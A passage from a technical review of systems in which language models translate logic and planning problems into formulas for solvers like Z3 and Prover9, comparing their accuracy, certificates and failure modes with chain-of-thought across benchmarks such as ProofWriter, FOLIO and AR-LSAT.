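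A uniqueness check tests whether the formulas fix an answer, and wrong formulas can do that too. Ye and colleagues give an example in which Martin rings a small bell and a big bell 52 times in total. The number for the small bell is 4 more than a third of the number for the big one, so the big bell rings 36 times. The model multiplied by 4 instead of adding 4:

`small_bell_rings = big_bell_rings * 1 / 3 * 4`

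Together with the total, this equation has exactly one solution, in which the big bell rings 156/7 times, or about 22.3. A reader would notice that the number of rings must be whole, but the formulas did not require this, so SatLM returned the answer without a warning.

### Checking the solver's work

The guarantee also assumes that the solver is sound, but solvers are large programs with bugs. A soundness bug makes a solver report that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable, or the reverse. The public bug trackers of Z3 and cvc5, another widely used SMT solver, document cases of both. Testers can find these bugs with formulas whose status they know in advance. For instance, they can combine two satisfiable formulas so that the result must also be satisfiable, and if the solver reports "unsatisfiable", it has a bug. Many of the known cases involve text strings or products of unknowns, which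 logic puzzles seldom need.

A proof certificate protects against bugs in the solver. The solver records its reasoning in enough detail for a small, separate program to check it. Users then have to trust only the checker, which can be far simpler than the solver because it doesn't search. It checks a resolution step by comparing three clauses, and a satisfying assignment by substituting the values into the formulas and confirming that they are true.

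Each type of solver has its own certificates for unsatisfiability:

- SAT solvers use a format called DRAT. The file lists the clauses that the solver added during its search, ending with the empty clause, and those it deleted.
- SMT solvers have to record steps in arithmetic and other theories as well. Alethe and LFSC are two formats for this, and cvc5 can write both. Alethe gives every step the name of a rule and the earlier steps it depends on. LFSC keeps the rules themselves in a separate file that the checker reads, so that the same checker can handle new theories.
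- Resolution provers print a proof object. Prover9 marks each line of a proof with the rule it used and the lines it started from. A tool called Prooftrans can expand this into smaller steps, and a checker called Ivy can verify the result. Ivy's developers used yet another prover, ACL2, to verify Ivy.

Suppose the solver, given the faithful version of the cockpit rule, has added the clause ¬MayEnter(ben). A DRAT checker tests this clause by assuming that Ben may enter and working out what follows. The rule then makes Pilot(ben) true, which contradicts the premise that Ben has no licence. The clause therefore follows from the formulas, and the checker accepts it. DRAT also permits some clauses that do not follow from the formulas, provided that adding them cannot make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable.

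Z3 has its own proof format, so anyone who wants an Alethe or LFSC certificate has to give the same formulas to another solver, such as cvc5.

In the Lean experiments by Kim and colleagues, the language model writes the proof and Lean's kernel checks it. This returns the search for a proof to the model without weakening the guarantee, since the kernel rejects invalid proofs whatever their origin. But the kernel and every other checker described here would accept the derivation concluding that Ana may enter, because they test whether the steps follow from the formulas, and with the reversed rule the steps do follow.

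### Which premises the proof used

An unsatisfiable core is an unsatisfiable subset of an unsatisfiable set of formulas. Z3 can return one if the user names each formula beforehand. A resolution prover's proof gives the same information, because it begins with the premises it uses.

For "Ben may not enter", the core consists of the cockpit rule, the premise that Ben has no licence, and the negated query. It does not include the premise about Ana, so a reader checking the translation behind this answer can skip that premise. The proof would still work if that premise were mistranslated.

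The saving is larger in longer problems. In SatLM's example about whether the bald eagle visits the dog, the translation has more than fifteen formulas, but the proof needs only six: the fact that the eagle is red and five rules. The remaining formulas, such as those about what the rabbit sees, cannot affect the result. For "Ana may enter" with the reversed rule, the core contains that rule and Pilot(ana), so the reader would have only two premises to compare with the English, one of which would be wrong.

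Cores have some limitations as a list of formulas to check. Z3 does not always return the smallest core, so a core may include formulas the proof doesn't need. A problem can also have several cores if there is more than one way to reach the contradiction. An Uncertain answer has no core, because both sets are satisfiable. A premise that the model left out of its translation does not appear in any core. If a core contains neither the query nor its negation, the premises contradict one another, and the proof does not support the answer.

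### What the three systems keep

All three systems use solvers that could supply evidence of this kind, but Logic-LM returns only an option, SatLM only the value of the query, and LINC only the winning label.

Ye and colleagues note that all the solvers they considered can produce a proof, and that requesting it could recover the chain of reasoning. SatLM does not need the proof to answer a question, and none of the three procedures uses a separate program to check one.

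This loss is easy to repair if the system has saved the formulas. Anyone can run them through the solver again and ask for a proof or a core, or use a different solver to guard against bugs. If the system saved only the label, the language model has to translate the problem again and may produce different formulas, particularly in LINC, where the wording is partly random.

The certificate applies to the formulas that the solver received, so those are the ones that should be saved. SatLM converts its simplified syntax for Z3 by searching for and replacing patterns, and Garrette and Klein's wrapper simplifies and converts each formula before calling Prover9. If the conversion has a bug, a reader who checks the formulas from before conversion may approve one that the solver never received.

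### Outside the certificate

Even a faithful translation with a checked proof does not establish that the premises are true. If the airline also admits safety inspectors, "Only licensed pilots may enter the cockpit" is false, and Ben might be allowed in after all. This hardly matters in the test collections, where the task is to determine what follows from the given premises, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to let Ben in.

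Some premises may come from the model rather than the text. Ye and colleagues found that their model often had to add common knowledge while translating, such as that red is a primary colour. The solver treats these additions like any other premise, and would do the same with false or invented ones.

The certificate also doesn't cover the step that turns the solver's result back into English. In the vehicle puzzle, the solver assigns the station wagon the number 1, which stands for the oldest. If an interpreter read 1 as the newest, it would report a false sentence from a correct solution. Logic-LM's fixed rules make this error unlikely, but the version that uses a language model as the interpreter lacks that protection. The certificate doesn't cover LINC's majority vote either, since no solver can certify that the translations behind the majority answer are correct.

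Logic-LM's fallback answers come from chain-of-thought and have no certificate, so its accuracy score mixes certified answers with uncertified ones.

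## Did solvers beat chain-of-thought in the first experiments?

In most of the 2023 comparisons, a language model answered more questions correctly when a solver worked from its formulas than when the model reasoned in prose with chain-of-thought. The gains tended to be larger on templated problems such as ProofWriter than on FOLIO, which is written in natural English. With GPT-4, the strongest model in these experiments, chain-of-thought clearly beat the solver on one dataset and roughly tied with it on another.

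### The results with GPT-4

Pan and colleagues tested each model in three ways: it answered directly, it used chain-of-thought, or it worked as part of Logic-LM without the repair loop. These are GPT-4's scores, in percent:

| Dataset | Questions | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 500 | 77.40 | 98.79 | 83.20 |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 52.67 | 68.11 | 79.66 |
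| FOLIO | 204 | 69.11 | 70.58 | 78.92 |
| LogicalDeduction | 300 | 71.33 | 75.25 | 87.63 |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 33.33 | 35.06 | 43.04 |

Logic-LM beat chain-of-thought on four datasets by 8 to 12 points but lost on PrOntoQA by more than 15. The solver ran all 500 of GPT-4's PrOntoQA translations, and 84 still led to a wrong answer, so syntax errors can't explain the loss. Pan and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought suits PrOntoQA's questions, which a model can answer by reasoning forward from the facts. Chain-of-thought already scored close to 99%, so a solver could add almost nothing, while each translation was another chance to make a mistake.

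The paper's abstract gives larger numbers, with average relative gains of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chain-of-thought. On AR-LSAT, for instance, the rise from 35.06% to 43.04% is 8 percentage points but a 23% relative gain. Each average in the abstract is the mean of 15 such gains, one for each combination of three models and five datasets. In percentage points, Logic-LM's average over the five datasets was about 9 above chain-of-thought for GPT-3.5 (61 against 52) and about 5 above it for GPT-4 (74.5 against 69.6).

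With GPT-4, LINC beat chain-of-thought on ProofWriter but not on FOLIO. It scored 98.3% on 360 ProofWriter questions, 26 points higher than chain-of-thought. On 182 FOLIO questions, it scored 72.5% and chain-of-thought scored 75.3%.

On FOLIO, chain-of-thought got five more questions right than LINC. Chain-of-thought alone was right on 29 questions, and LINC alone was right on 24. Olausson and colleagues tested whether this split could be due to chance and found p = 0.58, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

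### How many answers came from the solver?

Logic-LM's scores include its fallback answers, which no solver produced. How much this matters depends on the execution rate, the share of translations that the solver accepts and runs. Pan and colleagues report it for two models, along with the share of correct answers among the translations that ran (all in percent, before any repairs):

| Dataset | GPT-3.5: ran | GPT-4: ran | GPT-3.5: correct if run | GPT-4: correct if run |
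|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 99.4 | 100.0 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 87.3 | 99.0 | 73.6 | 79.6 |
| FOLIO | 66.7 | 79.9 | 61.8 | 80.4 |
| LogicalDeduction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 11.3 | 32.6 | 57.7 | 60.0 |

On AR-LSAT, only about 75 of GPT-4's 230 translations ran, and 45 of those gave the right answer. Logic-LM got 99 questions right in total, so the other 54 correct answers, more than half, came from chain-of-thought and have no solver derivation behind them.

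The solver did help where it ran. Chain-of-thought alone answered 81 AR-LSAT questions correctly. If the fallback gave the same answers as that baseline, 54 of the 81 were on questions whose translation failed, which leaves 27 on the 75 questions that reached the solver, about a third of the test. That is 36%, compared with the solver's 60%, so the solver's accuracy was not just a result of GPT-4 translating the questions it already found easy. GPT-4 gained nothing on the rest of the test, where it used the fallback.

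GPT-3.5 managed a working translation for only one AR-LSAT question in nine, and its score hardly moved: 25.54% with Logic-LM and 22.51% with chain-of-thought.

### Weaker models

On FOLIO, LINC helped the smallest model most. StarCoder+, an open 15.5-billion-parameter model trained mostly on code, scored 56.0% with LINC and 41.8% with chain-of-thought. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% with LINC and 54.9% with the best alternative method. On ProofWriter, GPT-3.5 scored 96.4% with LINC, about 52 points above its chain-of-thought score, and StarCoder+ with LINC beat GPT-4 with chain-of-thought by 10 points. Olausson and colleagues searched StarCoder+'s training data and found neither dataset in it, so memorized answers don't explain its results.

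SatLM's main experiments used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on code. Ye and colleagues compared SatLM with chain-of-thought and, where possible, with the approach in which the model writes a Python program. The table shows accuracy in percent with one sample per question:

| Dataset | Questions | Chain-of-thought | Python program | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM (school word problems) | 1,319 | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
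| GSM-Sys (word problems that need systems of equations) | 547 | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| Algebra (textbook problems) | 222 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 23.5 | – | 35.0 |
| BoardgameQA (rules that call for background knowledge) | 3,000 | 60.7 | – | 79.4 |
| CLUTRR (family relations in a story) | 1,042 | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| ProofWriter | 1,000 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |

SatLM beat chain-of-thought on every dataset. A Python program did as well as SatLM only on GSM, where many problems already present the calculation in order. On datasets such as GSM-Sys and Algebra, where the other two methods required the model to rearrange equations first, SatLM led both by more than 20 points.

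The three systems' ProofWriter scores are not comparable because Ye and colleagues used the closed-world version, which has no Unknown label, while Pan and colleagues and Olausson and colleagues used the open-world version. Even when answering directly, code-davinci-002 scored 76.6% on the closed-world questions.

A solver is useful only if the model can translate the problem into formulas. Code-davinci-001, an older and less capable model, scored 16.5% on GSM-Sys with SatLM, just one point more than with Python programs. On ProofWriter, whose sentences are far easier to put into formulas, it scored 86.6% with SatLM and 63.8% with Python programs.

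### Was it the formulas or the solver?

A system like LINC differs from chain-of-thought in two ways. The model writes formulas, and a solver reasons from them. Writing the formulas might help by itself, since it forces the model to go through the premises one at a time.

Olausson and colleagues tested a condition they call Scratchpad, in which the model writes the same formulas as in LINC but then gives the answer itself, without Prover9. It was not clearly better than answering directly. On FOLIO, StarCoder+ with Scratchpad did no better than a program that always answers "Uncertain". On ProofWriter, Scratchpad did not seem to improve on direct answers, although LINC came close to a perfect score there with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The formulas contained the information needed, but the models couldn't draw the conclusion from them in one step.

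Scratchpad leaves no room for reasoning between the formulas and the answer, so it is a hard test. Ye and colleagues ran a similar variant of SatLM and added a gentler one, the "CoT solver", in which the model writes the constraints and then solves them step by step in prose. Accuracy in percent:

| | GSM-Sys | GSM | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 21.0 | 22.2 | 41.2 |
| Constraints, then direct answer | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
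| Chain-of-thought | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| Constraints, then chain-of-thought | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Constraints, then Z3 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 68.3 |

SatLM beat ordinary chain-of-thought by 23 points on GSM-Sys. Writing the constraints first accounts for 8 of those points, and replacing the model's own reasoning with Z3 accounts for the other 15. On CLUTRR, the constraints added 8 points and Z3 added 19. On GSM, the constraints added half a point and Z3 added about 9. The solver therefore produced most of the gain on all three datasets, but stating the problem before solving it also helped on GSM-Sys and CLUTRR.

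Ye and colleagues examined 40 cases in which Z3 found the right answer and the CoT solver didn't. On GSM-Sys, 72.5% of the CoT failures were planning errors, meaning that the chain of reasoning itself was wrong. On GSM and CLUTRR, slightly more than half were execution errors, meaning that the model had a correct plan but made a mistake carrying it out. An ordinary program can also prevent arithmetic mistakes, which is consistent with the near-tie between SatLM and Python programs on GSM.

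### Longer deductions

If solvers help because they take over the deduction, their advantage should grow with the number of steps a question requires. On ProofWriter it did. Pan and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of five subsets, which allow up to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 steps. Logic-LM's lead over chain-of-thought was 7.1%, 5.0%, 12.7%, 20.0% and 39.4%. (These percentages are probably relative, like the headline figures, since the largest lead on ProofWriter in the main results was 23 points.)

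LINC shows the same pattern. With GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought solved some one-step questions but did no better than guessing on longer ones, while LINC was almost perfect at every length. With GPT-4, chain-of-thought stayed above chance at every length but got worse as the proofs got longer, while LINC's accuracy did not fall. With StarCoder+, LINC lost some accuracy on longer proofs, which Olausson and colleagues attributed to difficulty translating the larger problems.

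On BoardgameQA, by contrast, SatLM's lead over chain-of-thought shrank as questions required more steps, from 22.9 points with one step to 20.9 with two and 12.5 with three. Both methods became less accurate, but SatLM's accuracy fell faster, from 87.6% to 69.0%.

Pan and colleagues expected translation to be about equally hard however many steps a question takes. This expectation is plausible for ProofWriter, where each sentence becomes one simple formula whether or not the proof uses it. In BoardgameQA, the model also has to supply background knowledge, and a longer proof may depend on more of it. If one fact is missing, the solver can't complete the proof. The prompts may also have contributed, because Ye and colleagues used two-step examples when the three-step ones were too long for the model's context window.

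### How fair were the comparisons?

Olausson and colleagues suggest that ProofWriter's templated sentences are unusually easy to formalize. Execution rates support this, since 99.0% of GPT-4's ProofWriter translations ran, compared with 79.9% for FOLIO and 32.6% for AR-LSAT. Success on ProofWriter is therefore weak evidence that solvers would help with contracts or medical guidelines. *Leveraging LLMs for Hypothetical Deduction in Logical Inference* (2024) later tested SatLM with GPT-4o on ProofWriter and on LogiQA, a set of exam questions in ordinary prose. SatLM did well on ProofWriter and poorly on LogiQA, though this test comes from the developers of a competing method. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, reran LINC with five models newer than those of 2023, and on average it again beat chain-of-thought on ProofWriter and trailed it on FOLIO.

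Voting favoured LINC to some extent. Olausson and colleagues took ten samples per question for every method, but on FOLIO only LINC benefited from the extra samples. Syntax errors affected 38% of StarCoder+'s translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's, but with ten attempts at least one is likely to run. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), which reused LINC's setup, makes the same point about LINC's susceptibility to Prover9 errors. With one sample per question, LINC's lead for the weaker models would have been smaller. Voting can't account for the gains of Logic-LM and SatLM, though, because their scores above come from single samples.

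The worked examples in the prompt may also have hurt chain-of-thought on ProofWriter, but they were probably not its main problem. In the LINC experiments, the examples all came from FOLIO, which has shorter lists of premises than ProofWriter. Olausson and colleagues think this difference may have hurt chain-of-thought more than LINC, because in LINC the model only has to translate one sentence after another. But Pan and colleagues took their examples from ProofWriter itself, and GPT-4 with chain-of-thought still scored only 68%, slightly below the roughly 72% it reached in the LINC experiments.

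SatLM shows how much the examples in a prompt can change a score. Ye and colleagues replaced one of the eight examples in a widely used arithmetic prompt with a problem from GSM-Sys. Chain-of-thought's accuracy on GSM-Sys rose from 35.7% to 46.5%, and SatLM's rose from 66.7% to 69.4%. With the original prompt, SatLM's lead would have been 31 points instead of 23. For AR-LSAT, three of the paper's authors each wrote a chain-of-thought prompt, and all three scored around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options.

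The choice of solver also affected the results. In *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) gave the same problems to GPT-4o with different solvers. On open-world ProofWriter, 99.83% of the translations for Pyke ran, but only 79.17% of the answers were correct. With Prover9, 95.67% of the answers were correct. Logic-LM also used Pyke for ProofWriter, and its result with GPT-4 was almost the same, with 99.0% of translations running and 79.66% of answers correct. Its modest score on ProofWriter may therefore reflect Pyke's one-way use of rules more than GPT-4's ability to translate. Pyke does not explain the loss on PrOntoQA, though, because GPT-4o with Pyke answered all 200 PrOntoQA questions in the same study.

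Lam and colleagues also tried to repeat SatLM's ProofWriter experiment, but the execution rate dropped from 99% to 20%. GPT-3.5 repeatedly omitted a bracket in the "for all" formulas. This error would not invalidate a prose answer, but it makes Z3 reject the whole translation.

### Faulty questions in FOLIO

FOLIO is the most natural test of first-order logic among these datasets, and part of it is wrong. Pan and colleagues used all 204 questions in its validation set. Olausson and colleagues checked the same 204 and removed 22:

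- In 8, the official label contradicts what Prover9 derives from the official formulas.
- In 10, the number of formulas doesn't match the number of premises.
- In 4, a formula has unbalanced brackets.

Only the first group clearly has wrong labels. The other 14 faults are in the official formulas, which Logic-LM is not given, so those labels may still be right. But with GPT-4 on FOLIO, Logic-LM leads chain-of-thought by just 17 questions, so a few wrong labels could change the lead noticeably.

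Some of the remaining 182 questions are also flawed. With GPT-4, LINC and chain-of-thought both failed on 21 of them, and Olausson and colleagues found that 16 of these were ambiguous or incorrect. Five had wrong labels because the official formulas were faulty. Four had a premise that is not a full sentence, such as "Either Zaha Hadid's design style or Kelly Wearstler's design style." Another four required the reader to guess that a name belongs to an animal.

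Leaving out the 16 questions would raise the scores to about 80% for LINC and 83% for chain-of-thought, with the gap still at five questions. Some faulty questions would remain, because this review covered only those that both methods got wrong. If a label is wrong and one method gave the same wrong answer, the question still counts as correct for that method.

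## Do solvers still help models trained to reason step by step?

On the standard tests, solvers hardly help models trained to reason step by step. Developers now train models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens habits that lead to correct answers. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared four leading models of 2025 with and without a solver, and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average. Using a solver clearly improved accuracy only on deductions longer than those in the standard tests.

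### A tie on three datasets

Wang and colleagues used 600 questions from ProofWriter, 500 from PrOntoQA and 300 from LogicalDeduction. The model either reasoned in prose or wrote formulas for a solver. On PrOntoQA, all four models scored 100% both ways. The table gives the other scores, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model | ProofWriter: CoT | ProofWriter: solver | LogicalDeduction: CoT | LogicalDeduction: solver | Average change, all three datasets |
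|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43 | 98.66 | 100.00 | 99.67 | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40 | 98.66 | 99.67 | 98.67 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.87 | 98.61 | 100.00 | 99.33 | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 98.60 | 98.66 | 100.00 | 99.56 | −0.13 |

In 2023, Logic-LM with GPT-4 led chain-of-thought by about 12 points on both ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction. That lead has gone because chain-of-thought got much better. On ProofWriter, it scored 68% with GPT-4 and at least 96% with each of these four models, which leaves a solver almost no room to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that their test excludes the repair loops and voting that earlier systems often added. That doesn't explain the lost lead, because Logic-LM's main results also came from a single translation without repairs.

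With the solver, three of the four models got exactly the same ProofWriter score, 98.66%, or 592 of 600 questions. This suggests that the eight misses have a common cause, perhaps in the program that converts the formulas for the solver. Wrong labels in the dataset are unlikely to explain all eight, because GPT-5 scored 99.57% when it reasoned in prose with worked examples in its prompt.

Chain-of-thought can still fail on short problems, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 on one whose premises imply that Bob is green. Claude reasoned that a person typically has one main colour, and answered that Bob is not white. The correct answer was Unknown, since no premise rules out being both green and white. A solver would have reached Claude's answer only if the translation had added a premise ruling that out.

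### Longer deductions

The ProofWriter and PrOntoQA questions in this test take at most five steps. Wang and colleagues generated longer ones with a method from an earlier dataset, ProverQA. A program builds a proof of the required length, a prover confirms the answer, and a language model turns the formulas into a story. One story is about a baker named Mason, with premises such as "If Mason gains reputation, then he runs a popular shop". These are the scores by the number of steps, in percent:

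| Steps | Chain-of-thought | Solver | Solver's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.33 | 96.00 | 0.67 |
| 3–5 | 90.00 | 90.67 | 0.67 |
| 6–9 | 78.67 | 84.00 | 5.33 |
| 10–13 | 66.67 | 75.00 | 8.33 |
| 14–17 | 59.33 | 73.67 | 14.34 |

On problems that take 14–17 steps, the solver method keeps 76.7% of the accuracy it has on problems that take 1–2 steps, while chain-of-thought keeps 62.2%. The scores are consistent with 300 questions per level, which would mean the solver method answers two more questions correctly than chain-of-thought at each of the first two levels and 43 more at the last.

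The solver method also lost 22 points, although a solver doesn't make more mistakes in longer proofs. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to translation, because a longer problem gives the model more chances to name a predicate inconsistently or apply a rule to the wrong thing. Pan and colleagues had expected longer deductions to be no harder to translate.

The overall scores average over large differences between types of question. At 14–17 steps, chain-of-thought scored 94% and the solver 98% when the correct answer was Uncertain. When it was True, chain-of-thought scored 43% and the solver 58%, and when it was False, they scored 29% and 56%. The solver's advantage was larger when there was something to prove. Across True and False questions together, it found the definite answer in only about 57% of cases, compared with about 36% for chain-of-thought.

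Wang and colleagues don't name the model behind these scores. It was probably GPT-5, because the error counts at the two lowest levels in their separate analysis of GPT-5 (15 and 34) are close to those in the table (14 and 30). In that analysis, four language models sorted 169 of GPT-5's chain-of-thought errors by type. About 76% were reasoning errors, 18% were invented facts, and 6% were empty or incoherent outputs. At 14–17 steps, reasoning errors made up 82.5%. This fits the idea that chain-of-thought fails because the deductions are long, but reasoning errors here also include misread premises, and a model that misreads a premise can mistranslate it too.

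### Irrelevant facts and rules

Wang and colleagues added two kinds of distraction to the problems with 6–9 steps. One kind repeats the problem's facts and rules with different names, so a problem about Mason also contains statements about other bakers. The amount of copying made no clear difference. Chain-of-thought stayed between 80.3% and 84.0%, and the solver between 85.7% and 87.0%.

The other kind adds new facts and rules that lead to irrelevant conclusions. From the lowest level of distraction to the highest, chain-of-thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0%, and the solver from 86.7% to 83.7%. Most of the fall in chain-of-thought came at the last level, so the evidence for a steady decline is weak. Both methods also scored higher at nine of the ten distraction levels than on the 6–9-step problems in the depth test, so differences between the question sets may matter as much as the distractions.

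Across all 4,500 synthetic questions, the solver's lead was about 2 points on problems with at most 6 rules and nearly 11 points on those with 12 or more. But problems with more rules often need more steps, so this partly repeats the depth result.

### How fair is the test?

Each method had one attempt per question. This makes the solver's contribution easier to see, but gives little evidence of how well either method could do with repairs or voting.

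If a translation didn't run, the system chose an answer at random. This rule greatly lowered the scores of GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5. When it reasoned in prose, it scored 98.8% on ProofWriter and 99.6% on PrOntoQA, but with the solver it scored 45.0% and 59.0%. Guessing would give about 33% and 50%, so most of its translations probably failed to run. Logic-LM would have fallen back on chain-of-thought for those questions and answered nearly all of them correctly.

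The translation prompts contained three worked examples, but the chain-of-thought prompts contained none. When Wang and colleagues added some, results on the standard tests barely changed. GPT-5 gained about a point on ProofWriter, which put it ahead of the solver, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost slightly less than a point. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the synthetic problems, where the solver's lead is largest.

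The selection of synthetic problems probably helped chain-of-thought. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to answer each problem from the English text and discarded the problem if the model's answer differed from the solver's. This removes badly worded stories, but it also removes sound problems that the model found too hard, where a solver could help most. On the other hand, the stories began as formulas, so they may be unusually easy to turn back into formulas, which would help the solver. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the solver's lead as an upper bound. The study doesn't show which bias is stronger.

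### Can a solver make up for a smaller model?

Since the solver does the deduction, a smaller language model might be good enough. Wang and colleagues tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that those with 14 to 32 billion come close to GPT-5 when a solver deduces for them. That conclusion rests largely on execution accuracy, which leaves out translations that didn't run. The overall scores of two of these models are more mixed (in percent):

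| Dataset | Qwen3-32B: CoT | Qwen3-32B: solver | Gemma3-27B: CoT | Gemma3-27B: solver | GPT-5: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 90.2 | 95.0 | 80.5 | 88.8 | 98.66 |
| PrOntoQA | 95.6 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 100.00 |
| LogicalDeduction | 86.3 | 96.0 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 99.56 |

Qwen3-32B with a solver came within 4 points of GPT-5 on every dataset. Gemma3-27B was about 10 to 19 points behind, and on two datasets it would have done better without the solver.

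Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters often failed to write valid formulas, although Qwen3 was already fairly reliable at 4 billion. The DeepSeek-R1 versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters failed almost completely because they kept trying to solve the problems in prose when the prompt asked for formulas. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models' training rewarded solving problems more than following format instructions, in which case training a model to reason can make it worse at translating problems into formulas.

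McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, found a clearer advantage for small models on easier problems. They generated 300 PrOntoQA questions with one to three steps and tested leading models in three rounds. When simply asked the question, GPT-4 scored 83% in the December 2023 round, GPT-4o scored 93.3% in September 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.7% in June 2025.

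Much of the early gain came from models starting to reason unprompted. GPT-4's answers averaged 2 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-4o's averaged 300. When a prompt told them to reason forward from the facts, the two models scored about the same, with GPT-4 at 95% and GPT-4o at 95.3%. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) covers models from the first two periods. The stall it describes ended with the 2025 reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which scored 100% with the same prompt. They are unlikely to have memorized the answers, because a program generates new PrOntoQA questions on demand.

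McGinness and Baumgartner then had three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters translate the questions for Z3. With the solver, these models scored between 98.3% and 100%, while DeepSeek R1, reasoning in prose, scored between 91.7% and 97%. Gemma3 12B with one worked example needed about a fifth as much computation as DeepSeek R1 did with the prompt that required the least. Z3 solved each problem in at most 10 milliseconds.

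In two versions of this system, Z3 also tested both the query and its negation, and if it gave the same result for both, the model had to repair its translation. This check works on PrOntoQA because every question has a definite answer, but it wouldn't work on FOLIO, where the right answer is sometimes Uncertain.

This experiment shows that on short, templated problems, a small model with a solver can match a much larger one with less computation. It doesn't show how much the solver added, because the small models always used Z3.

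### When the nouns no longer make sense

A language model may answer a logic question partly from familiar associations between words. One way to test this is to replace the nouns and keep the logic. In the cockpit example, "Only licensed teapots may enter the cockpit" would lead to the same conclusions about Ana and Ben if "teapot" also replaced the same noun in the other premises.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* applies this test to 81 FOLIO problems in an original and an altered version. It compares LINC with chain-of-thought in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and each method takes a vote over ten samples. These are instruction-tuned models rather than the leading reasoning models of 2025. Accuracy in percent:

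| Model | CoT: original | CoT: altered | LINC: original | LINC: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.65 | 61.73 | 60.49 | 56.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.65 | 86.42 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.89 | 90.12 | 70.37 | 74.07 |
| Gemma3 12B | 92.59 | 90.12 | 69.14 | 66.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.59 | 72.84 | 60.49 | 55.56 |

LINC's accuracy never fell by more than 5 points, while chain-of-thought's fell by 26 with Mistral and 20 with Llama. LINC was therefore more robust, but chain-of-thought was still more accurate with every model, by 5 to 23 points on the altered problems and by 3 to 20 points on the 204 questions of FOLIO's validation set.

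Asking the model to explain each premise before translating it raised LINC's scores on those 204 questions by 1 to 10 points, but they remained below chain-of-thought's. Typically, the model used predicates such as "Dog" and "CuteDog", which the solver treats as unrelated.

### Schedules and travel plans

Solvers should be well suited to planning problems, in which the constraints may be short but the number of possible arrangements is huge. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues tested this in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025), using 100 problems in each of four domains: scheduling a meeting, planning a trip, arranging to see several friends in one day, and logic grid puzzles. They tested six models, four of them reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B). Each model either gave the answer itself or wrote ordinary Python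 or Z3 code to find it. If the code failed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

In 12 of 16 combinations of model and domain, the reasoning models did worse when they wrote code. The two other models did worse in 4 of 8. (These counts add up to 16, but the paper's abstract gives a total of 15.) Python also beat Z3 in 15 of 24 combinations, even though Z3 comes with a search procedure and the Python programs had to include their own. Amonkar and colleagues note that models see much more Python in training.

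One of the trip problems shows how a translation can miss an unstated rule. A traveller has seven days to spend four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, which add up to nine. The plan works only if a travel day counts for both cities. The text doesn't say this, and the only hint is a sample answer in which one stay ends on the day the next begins. If a translation puts the traveller in one city per day, the solver will correctly report that no plan exists. A model that works out the trip in prose may detect the mismatch and reinterpret the problem.

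The solver had no advantage on larger problems here either. In 10 of the 12 combinations Amonkar and colleagues examined, the Python method was less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Most of the mistakes they inspected were constraints the model had written incorrectly, such as a meeting window with the wrong closing time.

The reasoning models usually wrote fewer tokens when they produced code than when they solved the problem in prose. Even so, they often tried to solve the problem when they were supposed to be describing it. In a sample of 160 chains of reasoning, fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about the code. In tests by Wang and colleagues, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 also tried to solve problems they were supposed to be describing.

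### Confidentiality agreements

Contracts are harder to translate than puzzles because they leave a lot unsaid. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, tested five models on 610 examples from real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage with a hypothesis, and the model has to say whether the passage entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (Neutral).

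The researchers labelled the examples by a strict logical standard. In one example, a clause allows a recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The strict label is Neutral, because the clause leaves open whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels.

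The models classified the examples in four ways. They answered directly from the annotation guidelines, answered directly from a more structured prompt, wrote formulas and judged those formulas themselves, or wrote formulas for Z3 to judge. Accuracy in percent:

| Model | Guidelines only | Structured prompt | Formulas, model judges | Formulas, Z3 judges |
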